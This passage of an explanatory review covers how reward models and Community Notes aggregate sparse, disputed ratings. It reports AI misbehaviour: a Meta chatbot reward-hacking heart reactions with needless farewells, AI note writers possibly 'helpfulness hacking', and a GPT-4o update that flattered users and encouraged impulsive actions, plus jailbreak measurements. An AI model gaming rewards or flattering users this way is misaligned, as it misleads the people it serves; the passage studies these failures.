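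When the classifier was wrong about a post on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 0.71. Training on the share of votes for each label reduced this to 0.65, and using a model with a separate output for each of 106 raters reduced it to 0.50. Neither change made the predictions on disputed posts more accurate. The separate outputs may have captured minority views, but the model averaged them to reach a decision, which could easily have removed those views. The study didn't test reward models.

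### How caution affects a minority

A lower bound penalises responses with few ratings, and a small group can't provide many. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about wedding customs. Only four raters know enough to judge a response about one small community's customs, and three of them approve. A response about more common customs gets 75 approvals from 100 raters. Both have 75% approval, but the Wilson lower bound is 0.30 for the first and 0.66 for the second. Even if all four raters approved of the first response, its bound would be only 0.51.

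This difference comes only from the size of the group, and more ratings would remove it. But if the bound also determines which responses people see next, people may never provide the additional ratings.

Treating disagreement as uncertainty has a different effect. Suppose people score a response +1 if they like it and −1 if they don't. If eight out of ten like it, the average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. Subtracting half the variance, as a developer might do with the scores of an ensemble, leaves 0.28. If only two out of ten like it, the variance is the same, so the subtraction lowers the score from −0.6 to −0.92. The table compares this method with subtracting the standard error of the average.

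| Score | 80% like it | 20% like it |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Average minus half the variance, 10 or 1,000 raters | 0.28 | −0.92 |
| Average minus one standard error, 10 raters | 0.35 | −0.85 |
| Average minus one standard error, 1,000 raters | 0.57 | −0.63 |

With 1,000 raters, the standard-error penalty almost disappears, while the variance penalty is as large as it was with ten.

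The variance penalty protects a minority from responses it dislikes. A bland response that everyone scores 0.3 now beats the one that eight people like and two dislike. But the penalty also lowers the scores of responses that only the minority likes. Under a KL penalty with τ = 0.1, the extra deduction of 0.32 makes such a response about 25 times rarer relative to one that everyone scores the same. This may be a good trade for a minority that mainly wants to avoid insults, but it is a bad one for people who want something most raters don't care for, such as technical detail or an unfamiliar style of poetry.

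When every rating is +1 or −1, this particular penalty never changes the order of two responses. If m is the average rating, the penalised score is (1 + m)²/2 − 1, which rises with m. The order changes only when some responses get more moderate ratings than others, as the bland one does.

### Shrinking toward whose average

Shrinkage can also work against a small group, depending on which average it shrinks toward. Suppose that 40% of all raters approve of responses in a certain style, but 70% of one group do. Four members of the group rate a new response in that style, and three approve. With a prior equivalent to ten imaginary ratings, shrinking toward the overall average gives 0.50, while shrinking toward the group's own average gives 0.71. After 75 approvals from 100 members, the two estimates are 0.72 and 0.75, so the choice of average matters most when there are few ratings.

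A small group's average may also rest on very few ratings. A developer can first shrink that average toward the overall average, then shrink each response's score toward the adjusted group average.

Using a group's own average helps only if the groups differ in taste, so a developer should check that they do before assuming that people of the same age or background like the same responses.

### Learning a spread of scores

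Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when ratings depend on something missing from the reward model's inputs, most obviously the rater's identity. They prove that with unlimited data, and with all pairs compared equally often, an ordinary reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another one.

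Borda count does not directly account for how much people care. The paper's example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to favor responses that leave the information out, which saves most users a little reading but could cost the others a lot of money.

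Distributional preference learning replaces the single score with a distribution of scores. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another predicts a probability for each of several score levels. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that the spread does not represent uncertainty from limited data, and it can remain even with many ratings. A cautious developer can rank responses by the low end of the distribution instead of its mean.

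They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. The training data came from Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the data given to the reward model didn't include which criterion they had used. The jailbreak rate is the share of jailbreak prompts for which the model scored the harmful response higher than a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often it gave the higher score to the response that raters considered more helpful.

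| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, lowest 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring each response at the 1st percentile of its distribution roughly halved the jailbreak rate compared with the ordinary model, but lowered accuracy by two points. A harmful answer can score very well under one set of instructions and very badly under the other, so its distribution has a low tail. The result is encouraging for safety, but the hidden split was between two sets of instructions, not two groups of people. The researchers also didn't train a policy on the cautious scores, so the test doesn't show what would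 happen when a policy is optimised against them.

Whether the same caution would help the low-income students depends on where each person's scale starts. Suppose including the grant information raises their score for a response by 10 points and lowers everyone else's by one. If everybody scores the response without it at zero, the lowest score with it is −1, so a cautious rule leaves it out. But if the low-income students score the response without it at −10 and the one with it at zero, leaving it out produces the lowest score, so the rule includes it. Each person prefers the same response by the same margin in both cases, so comparing the two responses can't show which case is true. The developer has to decide whether the students without the information are missing a benefit or suffering a harm.

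### Putting the worst-off group first

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes learning a separate reward function for each group of raters and choosing the policy whose lowest group reward is highest. This resembles the worst-case search in offline pessimism, but the reward functions being searched represent real groups instead of guesses about one true reward, so more ratings don't reduce their number. If the groups are unknown, the method alternates between assigning each person to the reward function that best predicts their choices and retraining each function on the choices of the people assigned to it.

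The experiments used GPT-4 to simulate two groups with different preferences. The table shows how accurately a single reward model predicted each group's choices, and how often each group's simulated raters preferred the trained policy to the starting one.

| Training data, majority to minority | Reward accuracy, majority / minority | Policy win rate, majority / minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% / 70% | 56% / 52% |
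| 2:1 | 73% / 49% | 58% / 44% |
| 6:1 | 72% / 45% | 55% / 48% |
| 10:1 | 72% / 42% | 55% / 45% |
| Worst-off-group method | – | 57.5% / 60% |

With a ratio of 10 to 1, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices worse than chance, and training on it made the policy worse for them. The worst-off-group method did well for both groups, but Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained it on evenly divided data, so the fair comparison is with the first row. The evaluation also used only 50 prompts. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also reports that optimising each group's reward separately narrowed the gap between the groups in a controlled experiment.

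Small groups are harder to help. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated a smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues in which the majority liked positive film reviews and the minority liked short ones. The method needed a minority share of about 20% before the two groups did about equally well. Below that, the minority's reward function was learned from too little data. The error bound for a group's reward shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. If a group supplies 5% of the comparisons and coverage is equally good, its bound is about 4.4 times as wide as that of the other 95%.

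Mukherjee and colleagues address this by learning a set of traits from everyone's data and estimating only how much each group values each trait. If everyone dislikes rambling answers, the majority's ratings help to identify rambling, and the minority's ratings are needed only to estimate how much the minority minds it. In their tests, this improved win rates by up to 20% over the worst-off-group method. Like shrinkage, the method uses other people's data, but it doesn't assume that the group's tastes are close to the average.

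If this objective were combined with lower bounds, having fewer ratings would give a group more influence instead of less, although the developer would know little about what the group wants. If two groups were equally satisfied, the one with fewer ratings would have the smaller lower bound, so training would prioritize that group. Even without lower bounds, which group is worst off depends on where each group's reward scale starts, and that can't be determined from comparisons. A very small group with extreme demands could also determine the policy for everybody.

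### Reward functions in proportion to raters

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* represents minority views in proportion to how many people hold them. Its criterion, *pairwise calibration*, requires a set of reward functions in which the share that prefers answer A to answer B matches the share of people who do. If 75% of people prefer A, three quarters of the functions should too. A developer can train a policy on each function, then show users answers from several policies, let users choose a policy, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight. With random selection, a 25% minority gets its preferred kind of answer about a quarter of the time.

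The method needs no information about who gave each rating. The paper argues that this is an advantage because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. It proves that the number of functions required is at most proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error in the shares. It also proves that a developer can remove functions that disagree with nearly everyone and lose only a limited amount of accuracy.

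The researchers trained functions one at a time, each on the errors left by the previous ones. On all four data sets, two to four functions matched the splits among raters better than any single function that picks a winner. That is a low standard, because a single function of that kind has a squared error of at least 0.0625 on a 75–25 split, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict the 75% exactly. The advantage of several functions is that each leads to a different policy, whereas training on one Bradley–Terry score mostly favours the majority's answer.

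Calibration can also treat errors as opinions. If everybody prefers A but picks B by accident a quarter of the time, a calibrated set will give a quarter of its weight to functions that score B higher, and some users will get answers that nobody wants. Small samples add more noise. When 75% of people prefer A and 25% prefer B, four raters split three to one for A only 42% of the time, and all four prefer A 32% of the time. The paper proves that this sampling noise adds the same amount to every set's expected error, so with enough pairs it doesn't affect which set looks best. The proof doesn't apply to raters' mistakes, which change the shares that the method is meant to match.

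*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) keeps raters' preferences separate by giving each rater a personal reward model, which is a weighted sum of a few shared functions. A "jury" of these models then votes on the candidate responses. Adding a person requires only a new set of weights, which earlier work suggests can be fitted from as few as ten comparisons. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, so that nearly identical responses don't split the votes of the jurors that rank them highly. In a small demonstration with simulated raters from different centuries, both the choice of jurors and the voting rule could change the outcome substantially. Freedman suggests that a diverse jury may resist reward hacking because a policy would have to exploit flaws in many models at once. But the jurors share their underlying functions, so if one function overrates long answers, every juror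 that gives it a positive weight will tend to overrate them too.

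## Rating systems in public use

Most of the tests so far used stored data sets or simulated raters. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, is a public system that has to work with sparse ratings, and X publishes its code and ratings. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if its score is high enough. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), named after the programme's pilot, introduced the scoring model. After 45 weeks of the pilot, the median note had four ratings.

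### A score that discounts political agreement

At first, Birdwatch recommended a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. A large political camp could meet that standard on its own. Wojcik and colleagues replaced it with a model that predicts each rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = general tendency + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

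"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The fitting procedure gives each rater and each note a position on a single line, with people who tend to like the same notes close together. In practice the line mostly separates left from right, although raters don't have to state their politics. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the last term is positive and accounts for part of the rater's approval, so less of that approval is attributed to the note's helpfulness.

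Suppose the general tendency is 0.17, a rater's leniency is 0.13 and the viewpoint the rater shares with the note adds 0.10. If the rater marks the note as helpful, which counts as 1, subtracting these three numbers leaves 0.60 as evidence that the note itself is good. X shows a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is less than 0.5 from the centre, and it passes some further checks.

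To test the model, Wojcik and colleagues ran a randomized survey in December 2021 that showed Twitter users misleading tweets, some with a note and some without. People who saw a note chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%. In a second survey in April 2022, the model's notes reduced agreement by only 26%. The team had used the December survey to choose between algorithms, so luck probably raised the winning algorithm's result somewhat, as it does for the top-scoring response out of twenty. But the April survey also included notes with lower scores, which could explain the drop equally well. In a later test during normal use of Twitter, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

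### About nine imaginary ratings of zero

The fitting procedure charges a penalty for large values, and the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoints. Wojcik and colleagues chose this because they thought showing a bad note would do more damage than missing a good one. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that under X's current settings the penalty has the same effect as adding about 8.97 ratings of zero to every note. If s is a note's average support after subtracting leniency and viewpoint, its score after k ratings is

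score = s × k / (k + 8.97)

This is shrinkage toward a low prior. (The Wilson bound for a perfect record has the same form, with 3.84 in place of 8.97.) Since the score must reach 0.40, a note with less support needs many more ratings:

| Average support | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.4 | No number is enough |

Support differs from the approval rate. A note that every rater marks as helpful still needs 18 ratings if each rating leaves 0.60, as in the example.

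A favourable rating can even push a note below the threshold. After 18 ratings with an average support of 0.6, the score is just over 0.400. Suppose the next rater also finds the note helpful, but is so lenient or so close to the note's viewpoint that the rating counts as only 0.3 support. The score then falls to 0.397, because a below-average value lowers the average. A volunteer who clicks "helpful" is unlikely to expect that the rating could help hide the note.

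### Notes that never get enough ratings

Laprevotte rebuilt X's main scoring model and looked at 529,847 notes that were waiting for more ratings and had passed the model's other main checks. About a third of them (178,783) had average support of at least 0.40 but too few ratings to reach the threshold. Many will probably never reach it, which is an example of the cold-start trap. Among the 152,749 that were at least 180 days old, 44.3% had received no ratings from eligible raters after their first day, and 68.8% had received none after their third.

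Laprevotte's calculation doesn't establish that X should have shown all 178,783 notes, because it assumes that later ratings would resemble the earlier ones. Some notes with few ratings have high averages by chance and would have dropped below 0.40 with more ratings. The penalty exists to keep those notes from being shown. The number of such notes can't be determined from the data, because the additional ratings were never made.

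Published notes often arrive late. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that X published 8.3% of the notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average of 26 hours. Meta, which uses a version of the same system, publishes about 6%. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that only 10% of a sample of widely shared false claims about two US hurricanes received a visible note, after 46 hours on average. The delay matters because most people see a post early. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that posts get about 50% fewer reposts if a note appears within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it appears after about 48.

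A scoring system can work with fewer ratings if it learns more from each one. X's main model for Community Notes gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for their viewpoints. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes adding an estimate of each rater's quality. In late 2025, X added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

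### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes comparing each waiting note with notes that X has already published. The method sums up a note's ratings in eight numbers, four for each side of the political line: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the centre. One note has stronger evidence than another if it has at least as much of everything except opposition, and no more opposition. X would publish a note if it met four conditions:

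1. Its evidence is at least as strong as that of five notes at the time X published them.
2. No note that X has rejected has evidence at least as strong.
3. Its total support is worth about eight typical ratings or more.
4. It would still meet the other conditions after one more rating, from either side, with the maximum weight of opposition.

The method adds up support instead of averaging it, so another favourable rating can never count against a note. The fourth condition is a small worst-case calculation, in the spirit of pessimism. Without it, the method would add 139,019 notes to those X published in the test period instead of 35,945, and the added notes would be of lower quality.

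Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, using only the ratings available at each point in time. The rule would have published 105,019 notes, compared with X's 91,670, including 75.4% of those X published. For the notes that both published, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours and a mean of 9.3 hours. The mean is larger because the rule avoided some very long waits.

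Laprevotte compared the quality of notes using ratings from people X had shown them to at random. Most other ratings come from people who happened to see the post and may already have strong views on its subject.

| Notes | Share of random raters who found them helpful |
|---|---|
| Published by both | 92.0% |
| Published only by X | 86.5% |
| Published only by the precedent rule | 85.8% |
| Added by lowering X's threshold from 0.40 to 0.31 | 83.8% |
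| Added by cutting X's penalty to a third | 81.3% |

The last two rows involve about as many additional notes as the precedent rule. Cutting the penalty to a third, which leaves about three imaginary ratings instead of nine, produced the worst added notes in the table. This is some of the best evidence from a public system that shrinkage keeps out weaker items. It isn't a pure test, though, because a smaller penalty on helpfulness also changes how much support the model attributes to shared politics.

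The results for the precedent rule have several limits. X's published notes scored 90.8% overall, so the additions would lower the average. X's main model had firmly rejected 12,898 of the additions, and about a third of those admitted early no longer met the rule's conditions when X would have fixed their status, normally two weeks after the note was written. If the rule waited until then, it would add 22,351 notes of about the same quality as X's own, but it would no longer be faster. The additions have a median of 50 ratings, so the rule doesn't mainly help notes with very few ratings, though some may have had fewer when the rule first admitted them. With 50 ratings, the penalty only raises the required support from 0.40 to 0.47. A replay also can't show how people would have reacted to the extra notes.

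### How a few accounts can block a note

The median published note scores 0.416 in Laprevotte's reconstruction, which puts many notes close to the threshold. If a note with that score has 50 ratings, two hostile ratings that each leave −0.3 bring it down to 0.393, and it disappears. Laprevotte simulated coordinated accounts that each add one rating to a note. The table shows how often established accounts succeeded against X's main model alone and against the model combined with the precedent rule.

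| Attack | Scoring | 1 account | Up to 5 accounts | Up to 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a published note | X's main model | 24.4% | 66.4% | 92.6% |
| | With precedent rule | 5.6% | 52.5% | 91.8% |
| Promoting a waiting note | X's main model | 0.2% | 4.0% | 66.5% |
| | With precedent rule | 2.7% | 17.7% | 69.3% |

A small group can block a note much more easily than it can promote one, because the threshold is cautious. The precedent rule makes blocking somewhat harder and promotion somewhat easier. X has safeguards that this simulation leaves out. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaming Consensus* that a few coordinated ratings from accounts posing as political opponents can also push weak notes over the threshold. X now checks scores against ratings it has requested.

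Truong and colleagues ran X's public code on simulated ratings, so they knew each note's true helpfulness. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish 1.3% of the helpful ones. With ratings as sparse and uneven as on X, it failed to publish around 40% or more, even though every rater was honest. The two simulations also differed in how much notes varied in quality, but missing ratings probably explain most of the gap in results.

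The team then added raters who marked down helpful notes from one political side. When these hostile raters made up about 20% of all raters, they could block every helpful note from that side without affecting the other. When honest raters were polarised and chose which notes to rate according to their politics, about 5% hostile raters could be enough to block most of those notes. X tries to exclude unreliable raters by removing those whose ratings match the final result less than two thirds of the time. But if enough hostile raters take part, they change the result and then appear reliable. The simulation shows that such an attack can work under the model's own assumptions, but it does not measure how often anyone tries one.

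### What agreement across camps protects and excludes

To see what the viewpoint term does for a minority, suppose 90 raters belong to camp A and 10 to camp B, at positions −0.5 and +0.5. General tendency and leniency together come to 0.3 for everyone, so a helpful rating leaves 0.7 and an unhelpful one leaves −0.3. With the raters' positions fixed and X's penalties applied, the scores are:

| Camp A (90 raters) | Camp B (10 raters) | Share who approve | Score |
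|---|---|---|---|
| All approve | All approve | 100% | 0.57 |
| All approve | Nobody has rated it | 100% | 0.30 |
| All approve | All reject | 90% | 0.22 |
| All reject | All approve | 10% | 0.11 |

Only the first note reaches 0.40. The note in the second row falls short despite ninety approvals and no objections, because the model gives little weight to support from only one side. The third would have passed the old 84% rule, but it fails under the new model because only camp B's opponents like it. In the December survey, Republicans found the notes chosen by the new kind of model about 10 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, and Democrats found them about three points more helpful.

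Camp B can block notes but can't get its own notes published without help from camp A. Pairwise calibration is very different because it gives a minority influence in proportion to its size. X's rule resembles the worst-off-group approach, except that X normally shows nothing when the camps disagree. That may be a sensible default for a label everyone sees, but a true note can fail because one side dislikes it. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme in different languages, raises this concern about claims that people can verify but still dispute.

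The protection also applies only to groups that the political line separates. If nine of the ten objectors are from camp A and one is from camp B, and they object for another reason, such as an insult to their religion, the model treats their ratings as ordinary disagreement. The note scores 0.49, and X shows it. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, found a second, largely separate line of disagreement, which they interpret as trust in institutions, and argue that the model should include more than one line. They also found that X publishes fewer notes in the smallest language communities because those notes get fewer ratings, not because the rule treats them differently. But the nine imaginary ratings lower scores more in small communities, where notes have fewer real ratings. With a support of 0.6, a note scores 0.55 after 100 ratings and 0.32 after ten.

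Disagreement often grows after X displays a note. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, studied 43,782 displayed notes and found that 30.2% later disappeared, especially notes on health, politics and posts by influential users. Once a note appeared, it received many more ratings. People who usually agreed with its author tended to support it, and people who usually disagreed tended to reject it. Chuai and colleagues conclude that this polarisation was a substantial cause of the disappearances. Luck probably contributed too, because a note's score fluctuates as ratings arrive and is more likely to pass the threshold for display when it is temporarily high. Some notes would therefore have fallen back below the threshold even if display had not changed how people rated them. To measure the effect of display, X would have to keep a random selection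 of qualifying notes hidden and continue to collect ratings on them.

X's rules for raters may also discourage dissent. Since September 2022, contributors' ability to write notes has depended partly on whether their past ratings matched the final results. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared the months before and after the change and found that the share of raters on the minority side of the line fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between political alignment and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial posts also received fewer notes than other posts.

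Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity. However, the new rule applied to all contributors, so there was no comparison group, and the programme opened to a much wider public within a few months. People who had joined before the change moved further than newcomers, which supports the conformity interpretation but doesn't settle it. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives a more favourable account, in which the scoring algorithm reduces polarisation among contributors. Ratings alone can't show whether people have become more open-minded or have learned which answer keeps their privileges. Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are, given their own habits and viewpoint, instead of by agreement with the result. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority would then keep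 their influence. In the team's tests, this weighting also predicted new ratings better than X's method.

### Training AI systems to write notes

Since 2025, X has allowed AI systems to write notes, but people still decide which ones appear (*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 2026). In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues, some of them X staff, propose also training the AI writers on the ratings, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback.

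Li and colleagues propose training a model to predict how different types of rater would respond to a new note, whereas an ordinary reward model would learn one score from everyone's ratings. The developer would use the predicted ratings to estimate the helpfulness score that X's algorithm would give the note, and use that estimate as the reward. A note that only one side would like would then receive a low reward, even before anyone had rated it.

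The proposal removes some of the protection that X's penalty provides. Suppose the model predicts an average support of 0.45 for a new note. Twenty real ratings with that average would give a score of 0.31. But a developer could easily generate 1,000 predicted ratings, and the score would then be 0.446, even though no one had read the note. The nine imaginary ratings of zero would barely lower it. A cautious developer would have to base the penalty on how well real ratings support the predictions, as in Zhu and colleagues' method, instead of on the number of predictions.

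Li and colleagues also warn that an AI writer could learn to produce notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". Raters would catch some of these notes, but not those persuasive enough to fool both sides. Training could also make all notes bland and inoffensive, so Li and colleagues suggest an extra reward for new styles and approaches. This form of optimism makes sense here because people will rate the unusual notes before most users see them. The supply of raters is a harder limit. If AI writers double the number of notes and the number of ratings stays the same, the average note will get half as many ratings, and more good notes will fall short of the required number.

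This is a research agenda, so it doesn't test whether the training works or whether the predicted scores stay accurate once a policy optimises for them. Meta has tested something similar live with its chatbot.

### Training on heart reactions

People who use Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a response to add a heart, called a "Love" reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used these hearts to train a reward model. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. A response usually has a single reader, so there are no other ratings to average. The training data label responses without a heart as negative, whether the user was delighted or annoyed.

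Han and colleagues trained the reward model on a million examples, increasing the share with hearts to 10%. They used it to score the responses of ten earlier versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions that Meta had seen in live tests. So a model trained on very sparse reactions can compare whole systems well, since errors on single responses largely cancel in an average over 10,000. But none of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts. As with Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models, accuracy on ordinary responses doesn't guarantee accuracy on responses that training has selected.

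For the main test, the team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety and differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
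|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The versions differed in only one respect and users didn't choose between them, so the extra weight almost certainly caused the extra hearts. The effect is small in absolute terms, an increase from about 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million messages. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain is about 1% to 19%. This interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, while a few enthusiastic users may give many of the hearts.

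The overuse of "bye" is a clear case of reward hacking. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. In one example, it answered several unclear messages in a row with farewells. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

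These farewells can explain only a little of the 28% increase in hearts. If a message with "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total. Most of the increase probably came from a warmer tone, and the increase was largest in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat. The warmer tone could be an improvement or a subtler form of reward hacking, depending on what people wanted from the chatbot, which hearts don't measure. Safety scores also fell in both versions. Users rarely reward a refusal, even an appropriate one, so the reward model sometimes gave refusals lower scores.

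The training used a KL penalty and best-of-4 sampling, but it didn't use a lower bound or otherwise adjust the heart predictions for uncertainty. The team suggests rewarding predicted hearts only when a response also scores high on helpfulness. That would address the useless farewells more directly than a penalty for uncertainty, because the link between "bye" and hearts was real and well supported by the training data.

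Hearts also reflect some people's preferences much better than others'. A reward model learns from those who react, and people who prefer a terse chatbot may rarely give hearts at all. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return in the second week. But those users may have been keener from the start, so this correlation between users doesn't show that training a chatbot to earn more hearts makes people return.

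### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a more public failure with users' reactions. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days after the release and began restoring the previous version the next day.

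Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The results looked good, as did most of the automated tests. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the numbers over the testers and later called that the wrong decision.

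The test had a comparison group, but it measured the wrong outcome, user approval, which the model had been trained partly to earn. In Meta's test, too, the rise in hearts did not reveal the farewells, which the researchers found by reading responses and counting words. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". To detect longer-term harm, it would have needed to keep some randomly chosen users on the old model for weeks and compare outcomes other than thumbs ratings, such as whether people had acted on bad advice.

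If people reliably give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, the ratings are biased even when there are many of them. More ratings, a lower confidence bound or shrinkage would not have solved this problem.

The thumbs are a plausible cause, but OpenAI's account can't establish how much they contributed. The same update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A full test of how these three changes combine would need eight versions of the model, one for each combination. Meta's test is better evidence of the effect of user feedback, because it varied only the weight on hearts.

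Neither company reports testing a cautious version of its model, trained on the same reactions but with a penalty where the reward model's predictions are poorly supported. Such a test would require giving that version to another randomly assigned group of users.
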